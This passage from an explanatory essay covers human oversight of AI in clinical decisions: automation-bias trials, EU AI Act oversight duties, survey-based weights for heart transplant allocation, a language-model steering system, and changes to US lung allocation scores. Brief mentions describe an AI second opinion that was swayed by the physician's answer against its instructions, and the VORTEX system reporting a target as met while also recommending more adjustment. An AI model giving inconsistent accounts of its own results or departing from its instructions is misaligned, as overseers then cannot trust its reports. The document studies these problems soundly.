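The drop can be much larger when people have learned to trust the system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Few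 hospitals would keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time, so these figures show how people react to wrong advice rather than how often they would get it. Experience also helped in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, a radiography study in which incorrect AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points among all participants and by 9.6 points among students.

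*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. In it, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Both groups received sound recommendations for the other three cases, so the drop on the flawed cases alone may have been about twice as large. It would presumably have been larger if every doctor had read the advice, since only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

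An overseer can also be misled without accepting the advice outright. A common measure of its pull is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate),

which is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI estimate. The AI estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did.

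In triage, partly correcting the software's suggestion may not be enough. Suppose a nurse would score a patient's urgency at 0.9 and the software suggests 0.3. If the nurse settles on 0.6, the error is halved, but the patient is still below the 0.8 needed to go first under the hard rule described earlier.

### Explanations, training and delayed advice

Regulators have called for explanations so that clinicians can spot a model's mistakes. Jabbour and colleagues gave half of their participants heatmaps, which highlight the parts of a chest X-ray that a prediction depends on. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 9.1 points with heatmaps and 11.3 points without them. That small improvement could easily be due to chance, although the confidence interval doesn't rule out a gain of up to 7.2 points. Some heatmaps exposed the flaw by highlighting low bone density in patients over 80. Bone density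 is related to age, not pneumonia, but a busy clinician has to work that out from a coloured patch.

Language models can cite sources for their answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians on 16 questions each. They first answered alone, then saw an answer with sources from a system called CORA, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

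In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians gave up their correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a source supported CORA's answer, and in 2 of the 25 where they saw no support. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. These 17 cases make up 2% of all 736 answers, but 35% of the 48 cases where CORA could have misled a physician who was right. A low rate of automation bias may therefore only mean that the advice was seldom wrong.

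Citations would help even less when the ranking gives a factor the wrong weight. A reviewer can confirm from a guideline that chest pain is urgent, but would not find in any source that bed turnover counted for too much in the ranking.

All the doctors in the Pakistani trial had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped, but the training was clearly not enough.

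Warnings have worked better. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, ran a similar trial with 72 physicians trained in AI and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. Because it received both aids, the trial can't separate their effects.

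A traffic light like this works only if the other models don't share the error. That is plausible when the error is a planted misdiagnosis, but less so when it is a preference. In the Boston triage audit, DeepSeek and Gemini both tended to rank women below men with the same symptoms, so either might mark the other's mistake green.

Another idea is to hide the AI's advice until the person has made a judgement. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 US physicians to see an AI's opinion either before or after giving their own. Scores averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, a difference that chance could explain. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for treatment, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher. The researchers planted no errors in the AI's advice, so the trial didn't test whether delay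 protects anyone from bad advice. The AI's second opinion may also not have been independent, because transcripts suggested that the physician's answer influenced its analysis, even though its instructions were to analyse the case first.

The best support for delaying an AI recommendation until staff have made their own judgement comes from outside medicine. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* bases the finding in its title on a randomised experiment with trainee teachers. But in *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025), three of the health professionals interviewed said that staff should see a high-risk warning for something like sepsis immediately. A hospital could reasonably show warnings that raise a patient's urgency at once and hold back suggestions that lower it until staff have made their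 own assessment, though a trial would need to test whether nurses then start to take the absence of a warning as reassurance.

### When staff reject good advice

People also ignore advice that is right. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians were wrong at first in 171 cases where CORA was right, and they still gave a wrong final answer in 61 of them. If the physicians had copied CORA every time, they would have scored 87.5%, about five points more than they did.

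By those figures, human oversight made the answers worse on average. This could be measured only because each question had a right answer. If CORA had ranked patients using a wrong weight, people who copied its ranking would have put the wrong patients first every day, and there would have been no answer key to check against.

There is less evidence from real triage. UMass Memorial Health, a Massachusetts hospital group, uses software called KATE to suggest urgency levels to its emergency nurses. TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage* reports that the nurses keep the final say and that managers assured the nurses' union that nobody would get into trouble for overriding the tool. A senior director said that triage accuracy had risen from about 55% to between 65% and 70%. The hospitals ran other improvement projects at the same time, so the tool may account for only part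 of the rise.

Early on, a nurse disagreed with the KATE software's rating of how ill a patient was, and about 20 minutes later the patient had a seizure. The director said that this won the nurses over. The case is a good reason to take the software seriously, but one memorable case can also lead a whole department to stop questioning its ratings.

Staff can sometimes tell when a score is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied workers who decide which calls to a US child-abuse hotline need investigating. A fault made their software show some incorrect risk scores. The workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had the caller's account as well as the score.

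Disagreement can also be useful even when nobody changes their mind. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), one physician spent longer on the patient because it felt like "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". Only seven of the 158 people who left comments described a similar effect, so it would be unwise to rely on it.

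Overrides can be unfair even when the software treats groups alike. Suppose software correctly puts 100 patients from the east of a city and 100 from the west in the fast queue, and staff move 10 of the eastern patients and 25 of the western ones back out. The hotline study examined how willingly workers followed recommendations to investigate and found no racial differences that would have added to past injustice, though it notes that researchers had seen such differences in other fields. Frequent departures from a ranking can also matter more than the weights used to produce it, a risk that arises when transplant services offer organs outside the ranked order.

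Little is known about whether nurses and doctors override triage software evenly. Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage in Primary Care*, describe a review of 22 studies of AI-supported triage, none of which used real patient data from primary care. They point out that studies based on written cases or old records can't capture overrides.

### What the law asks of an overseer

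The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

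Most of these abilities concern single outputs, so a nurse could have all of them and still miss a weight that is slightly wrong for everyone. The duty to watch for anomalies comes closest to covering this error, but a hospital could argue that software with a wrong weight is working as designed. Awareness of automation bias also looks like a weak safeguard, given how the trained doctors in Pakistan performed.

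Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, made a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight that such policies require, and that requiring it anyway helps to legitimise flawed tools by making them look safe. He also argued that the human overseer takes the blame when a tool fails. Green would instead require an agency to show, before it adopts a tool, that the tool is suitable and that the planned oversight works.

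In its defence, UnitedHealth says that only its doctors can refuse care, but nH Predict's forecasts may still influence when a patient's stay comes up for review.

Several replies to Green give good reasons to keep a person involved, but none shows that the person makes a flawed tool acceptable. People do catch some errors, as the hotline workers did, and removing them would leave patients with the same flawed tool and nobody to question it. A defender of Article 14 can also argue that it requires effective oversight, so a hospital that merely collects signatures would break the law. But Article 14 sets no test of effectiveness, and such a test is the part of Green's proposal that would do the most good. Green's first argument seems to hold for wrong weights in particular, as long as the overseer sees one patient at a time.

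### What an overseer needs

Oversight most obviously requires time. Rosbach and colleagues had experts judge half of the images under time pressure. The pressure didn't make them give up correct estimates for wrong AI ones more often, but when they did, their answers were further from the truth. According to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, an interview study from China, triage nurses have three to five minutes to collect a patient's information and assign a level. The nurses in that study were also vague about their responsibilities once AI was involved, and people who don't know that a decision is theirs are unlikely to challenge the AI's recommendation.

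An overseer also needs the authority to change the result, which assessors in Australia's home care programme lacked at launch. That authority is of little use if overseers risk punishment for exercising it. UMass nurses could depart from KATE's score without penalty, whereas naviHealth employees reportedly risked their jobs if they strayed from the predicted length of stay.

To catch a wrong priority, a person needs information from somewhere other than the software. A triage nurse can look at the patient, and the hotline workers had heard the caller. The sources that CORA displayed were part of its advice, so they were a poor check on it.

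Feedback on outcomes is harder to arrange fairly. The UMass nurse found out within 20 minutes that the override had been a mistake, but a nurse who wrongly accepts a suggestion may never hear what happened to the patient. Staff who learn only about the overrides that went badly will gradually stop overriding, so a hospital also has to follow up the patients for whom staff accepted the suggestion.

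With these measures, a nurse can correct single decisions, but someone still has to review the totals across decisions. Zhao recommends that studies record how the advice appeared on screen, how long people took to respond and when they overrode it. Those records could expose a wrong weight. For example, if 85 of 100 overrides moved a sicker patient ahead of one who would have left sooner, the weight on turnover is probably too high. This method works only while staff are willing to disagree with the software, because a department that always accepts the ranking produces no overrides to count.

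## Whose preferences should set the weights, and can they be measured?

Records of overrides can show that staff disagree with a weight, but not what it should be. Patients and the public also have a claim to decide, because patients live with the ranking and the public pays for the service and donates organs. Few people could say offhand that survival deserves a weight of 0.4, so researchers ask them to make choices and work out the weights from the answers. Much of this research concerns organ transplants.

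### Asking about patients or about results

In some surveys, respondents read descriptions of two patients and choose which of them should get a kidney. In others, they compare two versions of the whole transplant system, with figures for deaths, waiting and travel, and choose the better one.

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, propose asking people what the system should achieve, then having software search for the policy that best achieves it. They argue that asking people to choose between patients mixes up what they want with how to get it. Someone who wants fewer deaths on the waiting list will probably choose the sicker patient. But a very sick patient may live only a short time after a heart transplant, and nobody can tell from one pair of patients what a "sickest first"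 rule would do over thousands of transplants. The developers in New Zealand's Southern district also adjusted a policy according to its results, though by hand, when they cut the weight on ethnicity after looking at the lists it produced.

Surveying people about overall results works well for objectives such as survival, but some moral views are about how those results are achieved. A person may think it wrong to rank patients by their past drinking, however many years of life it would gain. A survey about overall results cannot record that objection, while one that asks people to choose between patients at least shows whether they take past drinking into account.

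### Turning comparisons into weights

A survey can also ask directly about the factors used to rank patients, rather than about the patients themselves. The analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty published in 1977, turns such judgements into weights, and the US score for donor lungs drew on it. According to an official description that Zilberstein and colleagues quote, anyone can take part. Participants see two factors, such as blood type and distance, and decide which matters more, all else being equal.

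In the standard method, participants also say how many times more one factor matters than another. Suppose a participant says that urgency matters twice as much as survival after the transplant, survival three times as much as distance, and urgency four times as much as distance. Each row of the table compares one factor with all three.

| | Urgency | Survival | Distance | Cube root of the row's product | Weight |
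|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.56 |
| Survival | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1.14 | 0.32 |
| Distance | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.12 |

Dividing each cube root by their total, 3.58, gives the weights. The answers are slightly inconsistent, because the first two imply that urgency matters six times as much as distance, but the participant answered four. With six, the weights would be exactly 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. These answers would still pass the method's consistency test.

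A more serious problem is that a weight means little without the scale used to score each factor, and the question "does urgency matter more than distance?" leaves that scale out. The participant would give the same answer whether the designers scored distance over 500 miles or 5,000, and might never learn which range they chose.

### Forty questions about heart transplants

Zilberstein and colleagues avoided this problem by showing amounts. They described each imaginary transplant system by six results they had chosen with clinical experts. "Hard-to-match" patients have blood type O or antibodies that rule out more than half of donors.

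| Result | Range of the scale | Average weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor heart | 5 to 22 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Patients without a transplant who are alive a year after joining the list | 50% to 100% | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Patients who get a heart within a year | 40% to 100% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Hard-to-match patients who get a heart | 20% to 80% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
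| Patients from poor areas who get a heart | 20% to 80% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Miles a heart travels | 0 to 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

In one question, the second system gave 0.7 more years of life per heart than the first and led to 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, but it gave 55 fewer transplants a year to patients from poor areas. Respondents could choose either system or say it was too close to call.

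Each answer rules out some weights. Suppose there were only two objectives, life-years with weight w and travel with weight 1 − w. If a respondent prefers a gain of 0.2 on the life-years scale to a gain of 0.3 on the travel scale, 0.2w is more than 0.3(1 − w), so w is above 0.6. If the respondent also prefers the 0.3 gain on travel to a gain of 0.1 on life-years, w is below 0.75. The software picks each question to split the weights that are still possible, and stops when the remaining error is small. With six objectives, this took an average of 40 questions, ranging from 17 to 74.

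The 26 people who finished came from academic communities. Each then answered ten more randomly chosen questions, and their own weights predicted 75.8% of the answers exactly.

A committee could argue about the weights far more easily as trade-offs than as numbers like 0.37 and 0.09. Given the ranges in the table, one more year of life per heart counts about as much as 4 percentage points of waiting-list survival, 15 points on the transplant rate for patients from poor areas, or 540 miles less travel.

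### What the weights changed

Zilberstein and colleagues used the average weights to build an allocation policy. They calculated the best allocation for January to March 2019, given full knowledge of which donors and patients would arrive, then trained software to imitate those choices without that knowledge. They tested the software in a simulation based on real records from April to December.

They compared it with current US policy, which sorts patients into 68 tiers by medical status, blood match and distance, and with a "greedy" rule that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years of life.

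| | Current policy | Greedy rule | Policy from the survey | Best possible with hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Waiting-list survival | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Heart within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Hard-to-match patients | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Patients from poor areas | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
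| Miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Total score | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of the best possible score | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The survey policy scores 0.133 higher than current policy, and the greedy rule, which uses none of the survey's weights, scores 0.122 higher. More than 90% of the improvement therefore comes simply from counting life-years. With equal weights on all six objectives, the survey policy still ranks first, the greedy rule second and current policy last.

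The survey weights mainly change who benefits. Compared with the greedy rule, the survey policy yields about a tenth of a life-year less per heart but raises the transplant rate by 5.4 points for patients from poor areas and by 3.3 points for hard-to-match patients. The greedy rule leaves hard-to-match patients worse off than they are now.

Waiting-list survival has the second-largest weight but hardly differs between the policies, so even a large error in that weight would have made little difference here. The question described above asked respondents to choose between 53.5% and 67.4%, a far bigger gap than any between these policies.

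The ratios in the last row are less precise than they look, because they depend on where each scale starts. Suppose the survival scale started at 80% instead of 50%, with each percentage point still worth the same. Nobody's opinion of any policy would change, but all four totals would fall by 0.168, and current policy would reach 0.47 of the best possible score instead of 0.66.

The life-years are also predictions, since nobody can observe how long a patient would have lived with a heart that went to someone else. Picking the highest predictions favours overestimates, as it does in software trained on past records, and scoring the result with the same statistical models does not reveal the error. The jump from 4.53 to about 10 years could therefore be much smaller in practice.

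### Twenty-six people and their average

More than half of the 26 respondents had doctorates, 16 were aged 35 or under, and only one lived in the American South. Another 22 people quit the survey after an average of about eight questions. Zilberstein and colleagues point out that 26 is comparable to the number of large heart transplant centres in the United States, but this doesn't show that the respondents are representative of patients, surgeons or any other group.

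Even a random sample of 26 would leave the weight on life-years uncertain by about 0.07 in either direction and the weight on waiting-list survival by about 0.08. The survey therefore can't show whether people care more about life-years or waiting-list survival.

An earlier paper on kidney exchange, *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), was more cautious about using such numbers. It put survey weights into the software that matches donors with patients, but advised against using them in a real exchange and recommended involving patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff. It is also hard to choose the right people to rate answers when training language models. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that about half of the raters OpenAI described were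 Filipino or Bangladeshi and about half were aged 25 to 34. They think better methods could fix this problem. A transplant service should find it easier to fix than most, because it knows who its patients are.

People in a representative sample would still disagree, so somebody has to combine their answers. Zilberstein and colleagues take the average. They argue that a policy with the highest score under the average weights also gives respondents the highest average satisfaction, as measured by each person's own weights. But averaging can hide strong minority views. The weight on hard-to-match patients averages 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.16, which is what would happen if 23 people gave it 0.045 and three gave it 0.55. In that case, nobody would hold the average view. The three would pull the average up, but if a policy needed a weight of 0.2 before it helped hard-to-match patients,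 the average would still be too low, even if those three were the only respondents who had ever waited for a heart that was hard to match.

Averaging people's weights also requires a choice about how to scale them. The method in the paper's appendix first scales each person's six weights so that their squares add up to one. Someone who cares about a single objective then contributes a total weight of 1, while someone who cares equally about all six contributes 2.45. Scaling each person's weights to add up to one, which the paper mentions as an alternative, would give single-issue respondents more influence. Neither method is obviously right, but a health service should choose one before it sees the answers.

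The list of objectives also limits what respondents can express. If one of the 26 cared most about rural patients, the survey could not record that preference.

### Do values add up?

In a weighted sum, a gain on one objective always makes up for a loss on another at the same rate. If the transplant rate for patients from poor areas falls by ten points, the same gain in life-years compensates whether the rate falls from 70% to 60% or from 30% to 20%. Many people would find the second fall much worse. Some would accept no gain in return for it, and they hold something like a hard rule, which no set of weights can represent.

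Zilberstein and colleagues give two reasons for using weighted sums anyway. One is a proof that if we assume only that people never prefer less of a good thing, the number of questions needed to find the best policy could grow exponentially with the number of objectives. This is a good reason to assume some further structure, though not necessarily a weighted sum.

The other reason is a test on the half of the respondents who had explained some of their choices in writing. The researchers gave three language models these explanations and the earlier answers, and had them predict each person's ten final answers. Language models are not restricted to weighted sums, so they could in principle pick up a rule such as "never below 30%". Of the 130 final answers from 13 people, the weighted sum predicted 107 correctly (82.3%) and the best language model set-up predicted 103 (79.2%).

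In this test, the language models found nothing useful that the weights had missed. This is weak evidence that people's values are additive, because a language model may be bad at the task. The first 30 questions were also chosen to avoid extreme cases, where a minimum would matter most. A more direct test would be to offer people the same trade when a group is doing well and again when it is doing badly, and check whether they still accept it.

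Accuracy rises to 91.2% if a wrong prediction counts as right whenever the model estimated a difference of no more than 0.1 between the options. That allowance is generous, since replacing current policy with the survey policy gains only 0.133. Some wrong predictions may still be due to the respondents rather than the model, because people don't always give the same answer to the same question.

### The same question on another day

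Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people online to choose between pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs, and six of these appeared in every session, with the patients and facts in a different order. People almost never changed their answer on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, but they changed it about 10% to 18% of the time on disputed pairs. In the larger of the paper's two studies, only 5 of 52 people gave the same answers throughout.

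Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this, because people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. They also changed their answers more often when their own weights scored the two patients almost equally. Such a switch matters little to the person answering, but it decides who gets the kidney.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Each patient was described by eight facts, including expected life-years, time on the waiting list, drinking and violent crimes. Participants changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the facts favoured different patients. The real rates may be higher, because the researchers excluded everyone who failed an attention check or dropped out.

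These percentages measure how often a person departs from their usual choice, so two answers to the same question will differ more often than that. If someone departs from their usual choice 14% of the time at random, any two of their answers will differ about 24% of the time. A model that always predicted the person's usual choice would still be right about only 86% of the answers, so the 75.8% in the heart survey may be closer to the achievable maximum than it looks. Asking the survey's respondents the same ten questions twice would show how close it is.

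A big survey largely averages out random changes in people's answers, but not changes of mind. Keswani and colleagues found that some people came to rely on fewer facts over time, while others varied without any pattern. Models trained on the least stable people's answers made 5% to 16% more errors, and the errors grew over time. If a service surveyed people once and used the resulting weights for ten years, the weights could gradually stop matching what those people think.

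Interviews show how some of these changes happen. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two participants changed their view on whether having dependents should matter when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Another said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't count, then used it as a sign of quality of life. Some participants' reasoning was hard to model, and some wanted more information before choosing.

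If people change an answer because they have thought about it, the later answer is a better guide to their preferences, but if they were tired, neither answer is better than the other. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes asking people repeatedly over a period so that the weights reflect lasting views. Repeated answers alone don't show whether a change came from reflection or fatigue, so a survey should also show people the answers they changed and ask them why.

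### Steering in plain language

A manager who wants to help a neglected group may prefer to say so in a sentence rather than answer 40 questions. *VORTEX* (Xiong and Tambe, 2025) describes software that accepts such instructions. A language model turns the instruction into a small bonus or penalty for each type of patient, which the existing allocation software adds to its usual score. After each round, the system compares the results with the previous round's and adds a comment on what changed to the language model's prompt.

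Xiong and Tambe tested it in a simulation modelled on the work of the maternal health organisation ARMMAN, in which a programme could reach 400 of 800 mothers each round. Half of the mothers had low incomes. An instruction to favour these mothers raised their share of the places from 22% to 75%, but made the programme's overall results worse.

The instructions were meant to express a slight preference, and the prompt set a target of 50%. Going from 22% to 75% is a complete reversal, since high-income mothers now had about the share that low-income mothers had before. A printed example for older mothers suggests how the system might overshoot. The system reported that their share had reached 53.3% and met the 50% target, but in the same message it recommended a larger bonus to reach 50%.

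The example also shows that a small shift can leave the programme's total score almost unchanged. Raising the share of older mothers from 47.6% to 53.3% lowered the score by less than 1%.

Xiong and Tambe prove that, under certain assumptions, the system settles on a result where neither the programme's score nor the match to the stated preference can be improved without worsening the other. One assumption is that the written comments point in roughly the right direction on average, which the message about older mothers gives some reason to doubt. The proof also doesn't establish which of these results the system will settle on. A 50% share and a 75% share could both qualify, and two runs from the same starting point ended at different trade-offs.

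With this system, the manager doesn't have to choose a weight, but the allocation still depends on one, which the language model sets when it interprets a word like "slightly". The triage audits found that language models have implied preferences of their own, which could affect that interpretation. A manager could guard against this by stating the desired share as a number and checking the result before any calls go out. The researchers wrote the instructions themselves, so nobody yet knows whether a real manager would recognise the resulting allocation as what they had asked for.

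## What happened where the weights were public, in organ allocation?

The national services that allocate donor lungs in the United States and donor livers in the United Kingdom rank patients with public formulas. People wrote these formulas, so they can't show how software behaves when it learns its own weights, as Liu and colleagues' network does. They do show what happens once weights are public, because both services have published years of results and changed their formulas since launch. A hospital that logged a learned system's weights would still need someone to notice a bad weight and someone willing to change it. Bad weights would probably be harder to notice in a learned system, because its weights can differ from one patient to the next.

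### How the lung score works

In 2024, 3,710 people joined the US waiting list for lungs, but surgeons transplanted 3,340 lungs from deceased donors, according to *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) makes the rules for allocating donor lungs, and a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees the network.

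Until 2023, OPTN's software sorted patients into classes, and the rules gave no single figure for how much urgency counted relative to distance. In *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021) worked backwards from past rankings to see whether a points score could approximate them. Experts had recommended such a score partly because it would show how much each factor counted.

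The composite allocation score replaced the classes on 9 March 2023. Its weights drew on the method of paired comparisons described earlier. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* gives the original weights and their 2026 replacements.

| Part of the score | Original maximum | Maximum since 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying within a year on the waiting list | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival over five years after the transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
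| Blood type | 5 | 4.72 |
| Antibodies that rule out donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Height | 5 | 4.72 |
| Being under 18 | 20 | 18.89 |
| Having donated an organ while alive | 5 | 4.72 |
| Placement efficiency | 10 | 15 |

The points for blood type, antibodies and height go to patients who match few donors, a group termed biologically disadvantaged in the rules. The operational objective, placement efficiency, gives more points to patients near the donor hospital, because long journeys cost more and are harder to arrange.

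As an example, two adults, J and K, have invented ratings from 0 to 1. Neither has donated an organ, and both are of average height and have no troublesome antibodies, so they get 0 for those parts of the score.

| | J | K |
|---|---|---|
| Risk on the waiting list | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Survival after the transplant | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Blood type | 1 (type O) | 0.2 |
| Placement efficiency | 0.2 (far away) | 0.8 (nearby) |
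| Total with the original weights | 37.0 | 36.5 |

J's total is 25 × 0.6 + 25 × 0.6 + 5 × 1 + 10 × 0.2 = 37. K gains six points on J by living closer, but J's greater urgency and harder-to-match blood type slightly outweigh that advantage.

Researchers had tested the effect of the distance weight before the score came into use. Physician's Weekly describes a simulation in which Maryam Valapour and colleagues compared six versions of the score with the old rules. Simulated deaths on the waiting list fell by 36% to 47%, and they fell further when placement efficiency had a lower weight. The researchers presented these findings to OPTN's lung committee, so the committee knew from the start that the weight on distance could lead to more deaths.

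The actual results were also good. OPTN's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy* reports that the death rate on the waiting list fell and survival six months after a transplant stayed the same. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review, adds that access seems to have improved for women, short patients and some patients with antibodies. These are before-and-after comparisons from a period when lung transplants were increasing anyway, so the score may explain only part of the improvement.

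### A correction that worked and still fell short

Patients with blood type O can accept lungs only from type O donors, but those lungs can go to patients of any blood type. Type O patients therefore compete with everyone else for the only lungs they can use.

The old rules gave priority to patients whose blood type was identical to the donor's, and the new score dropped that priority. Neeraj Sinha, in a public comment on OPTN's proposal, says transplant rates for type O patients then fell unexpectedly because the simulations had underestimated how much the priority mattered. OPTN changed the points for blood type on 27 September 2023, less than seven months after launch, and its 18-month report found the transplant rate for type O patients had risen.

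In October 2025 the lung committee compared the two years after the correction with the two years before the composite score (OPTN, 2025). Patients of every blood type were getting transplants faster, and significantly fewer type O patients were dying on the waiting list. But the other blood types had gained more, so type O patients were further behind than under the old rules.

Both findings can be true. Suppose that, of every 100 patients, the number who get lungs within a few months rises from 50 to 60 for type O and from 55 to 75 for everyone else. Type O patients are better off, but the gap has grown from 5 to 15, which a check of the type O rate alone would miss.

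The committee also learned that the correction could not go much further without raising the weight given to blood type. Type O patients already received all five available points, so the only way to help them within that weight was to take points from others. In the simulations, doing so cut the points for blood type A to zero and improved the transplant rate for type O patients only slightly. When the researchers varied the weight from 0% to 50%, higher weights narrowed the gaps, while total deaths on the waiting list and median travel distance stayed about the same.

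That remedy seems to have few drawbacks, but the simulation was based on records that mix lungs offered in the ranked order with lungs offered outside it. It therefore can't show what would happen if everybody followed the ranking. The committee agreed to take a plan based on these simulations to OPTN's board. Five weeks later, the board voted for a change that lowered the weight on blood type instead.

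### Lungs offered outside the ranked order

The board was trying to solve a different problem, which OPTN calls allocation out of sequence. When a donor dies, a regional organ procurement organisation is supposed to offer the lungs to patients in the order of their scores, but sometimes it skips down the list, usually to place an organ before time runs out. This matters for any ranking, because careful weighting doesn't help a patient whom staff skip.

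HRSA found that the practice had increased after the composite score began. Its representative told the lung committee that the increase was greatest where lungs now had to travel farther and arrangements had become harder. On this account, staff following the score had to work through a long list of distant hospitals and were abandoning the list.

Others on the call doubted that the score was to blame. A representative of one procurement organisation said it had placed only five lungs out of sequence that year. In four cases the donor's family or hospital had set a deadline, and in the fifth a transplant centre had withdrawn late. A committee member asked why the practice varied so much across the country if a national policy was causing it. HRSA's representative replied that the policy's effects had also varied by region, but conceded that the data on staff's reasons were poor.

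HRSA cited research that found lungs placed out of sequence tended to travel farther than other lungs. This doesn't settle the dispute, since staff might skip patients because the distances are too long, or an organ that many nearby centres have refused might end up far away.

Skipping seems to hurt type O patients. When staff followed the ranking, 87% of type O donors' lungs went to type O patients, compared with 78% when they did not. The best argument for what the board did next is that less skipping could help the same patients whom a lower weight on blood type would harm, and that a slightly worse ranking that staff follow might be better for patients than a good one they ignore.

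### The vote of November 2025

The board had asked the lung committee for changes that would reduce out-of-sequence offers, and the committee held an extra meeting on 20 November, the day of the board's vote. According to OPTN (2025), HRSA's data showed by then that such offers had fallen sharply and were approaching their level before the composite score. The committee was unanimously uncomfortable with changing the score while the problem was shrinking. But it agreed, by nine votes to none with three abstentions, that if the board insisted on acting at once, it should raise the weight on placement efficiency from 10% to 15% and adopt a new scale for distance.

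The board adopted the change as an emergency action by 30 votes to 2. It worded the resolution to cover every active organ policy with a similar factor. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), a patient group, wrote in a letter backed by 17 other organisations that the board appeared to have overridden the experts' unanimous recommendations. The board did override them on whether to act, but the size of the change was the committee's second choice.

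The board took the five points from every category except placement efficiency, in proportion to their weights. Waiting-list risk, survival after the transplant and patient access (the points for children and living donors) lost 1.39 points each, and biological disadvantage lost 0.83. Some opponents also wrongly describe the vote as taking all five points from biological disadvantage.

The effect is still larger than the move from 10 to 15 suggests. Moving from the bottom to the top of the distance scale used to be worth 40% as much as moving from the bottom to the top of the waiting-list scale. It is now worth 64% as much, an increase of well over half. If J's and K's ratings stay the same, J's total falls to 36.1 and K's rises to 38.9. K now gets the first offer, even though J is as urgent as before and just as hard to match. (In reality the ratings would change as well, because of the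 new distance scale.)

The committee had little time for modelling, but it found that deaths on the waiting list rose once the weight on placement efficiency went above 15%. At 15%, with the new distance scale, lungs in the model travelled much less far, and children and type O patients avoided most of the harm, but short patients remained vulnerable. The Lung Transplant Foundation's claim that modelling predicted more deaths therefore goes further than the official summary. But the board chose a weight at the edge of the range that looked safe in that analysis, and Valapour's earlier simulations had found fewer deaths at lower weights.

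### The objections and the official answer

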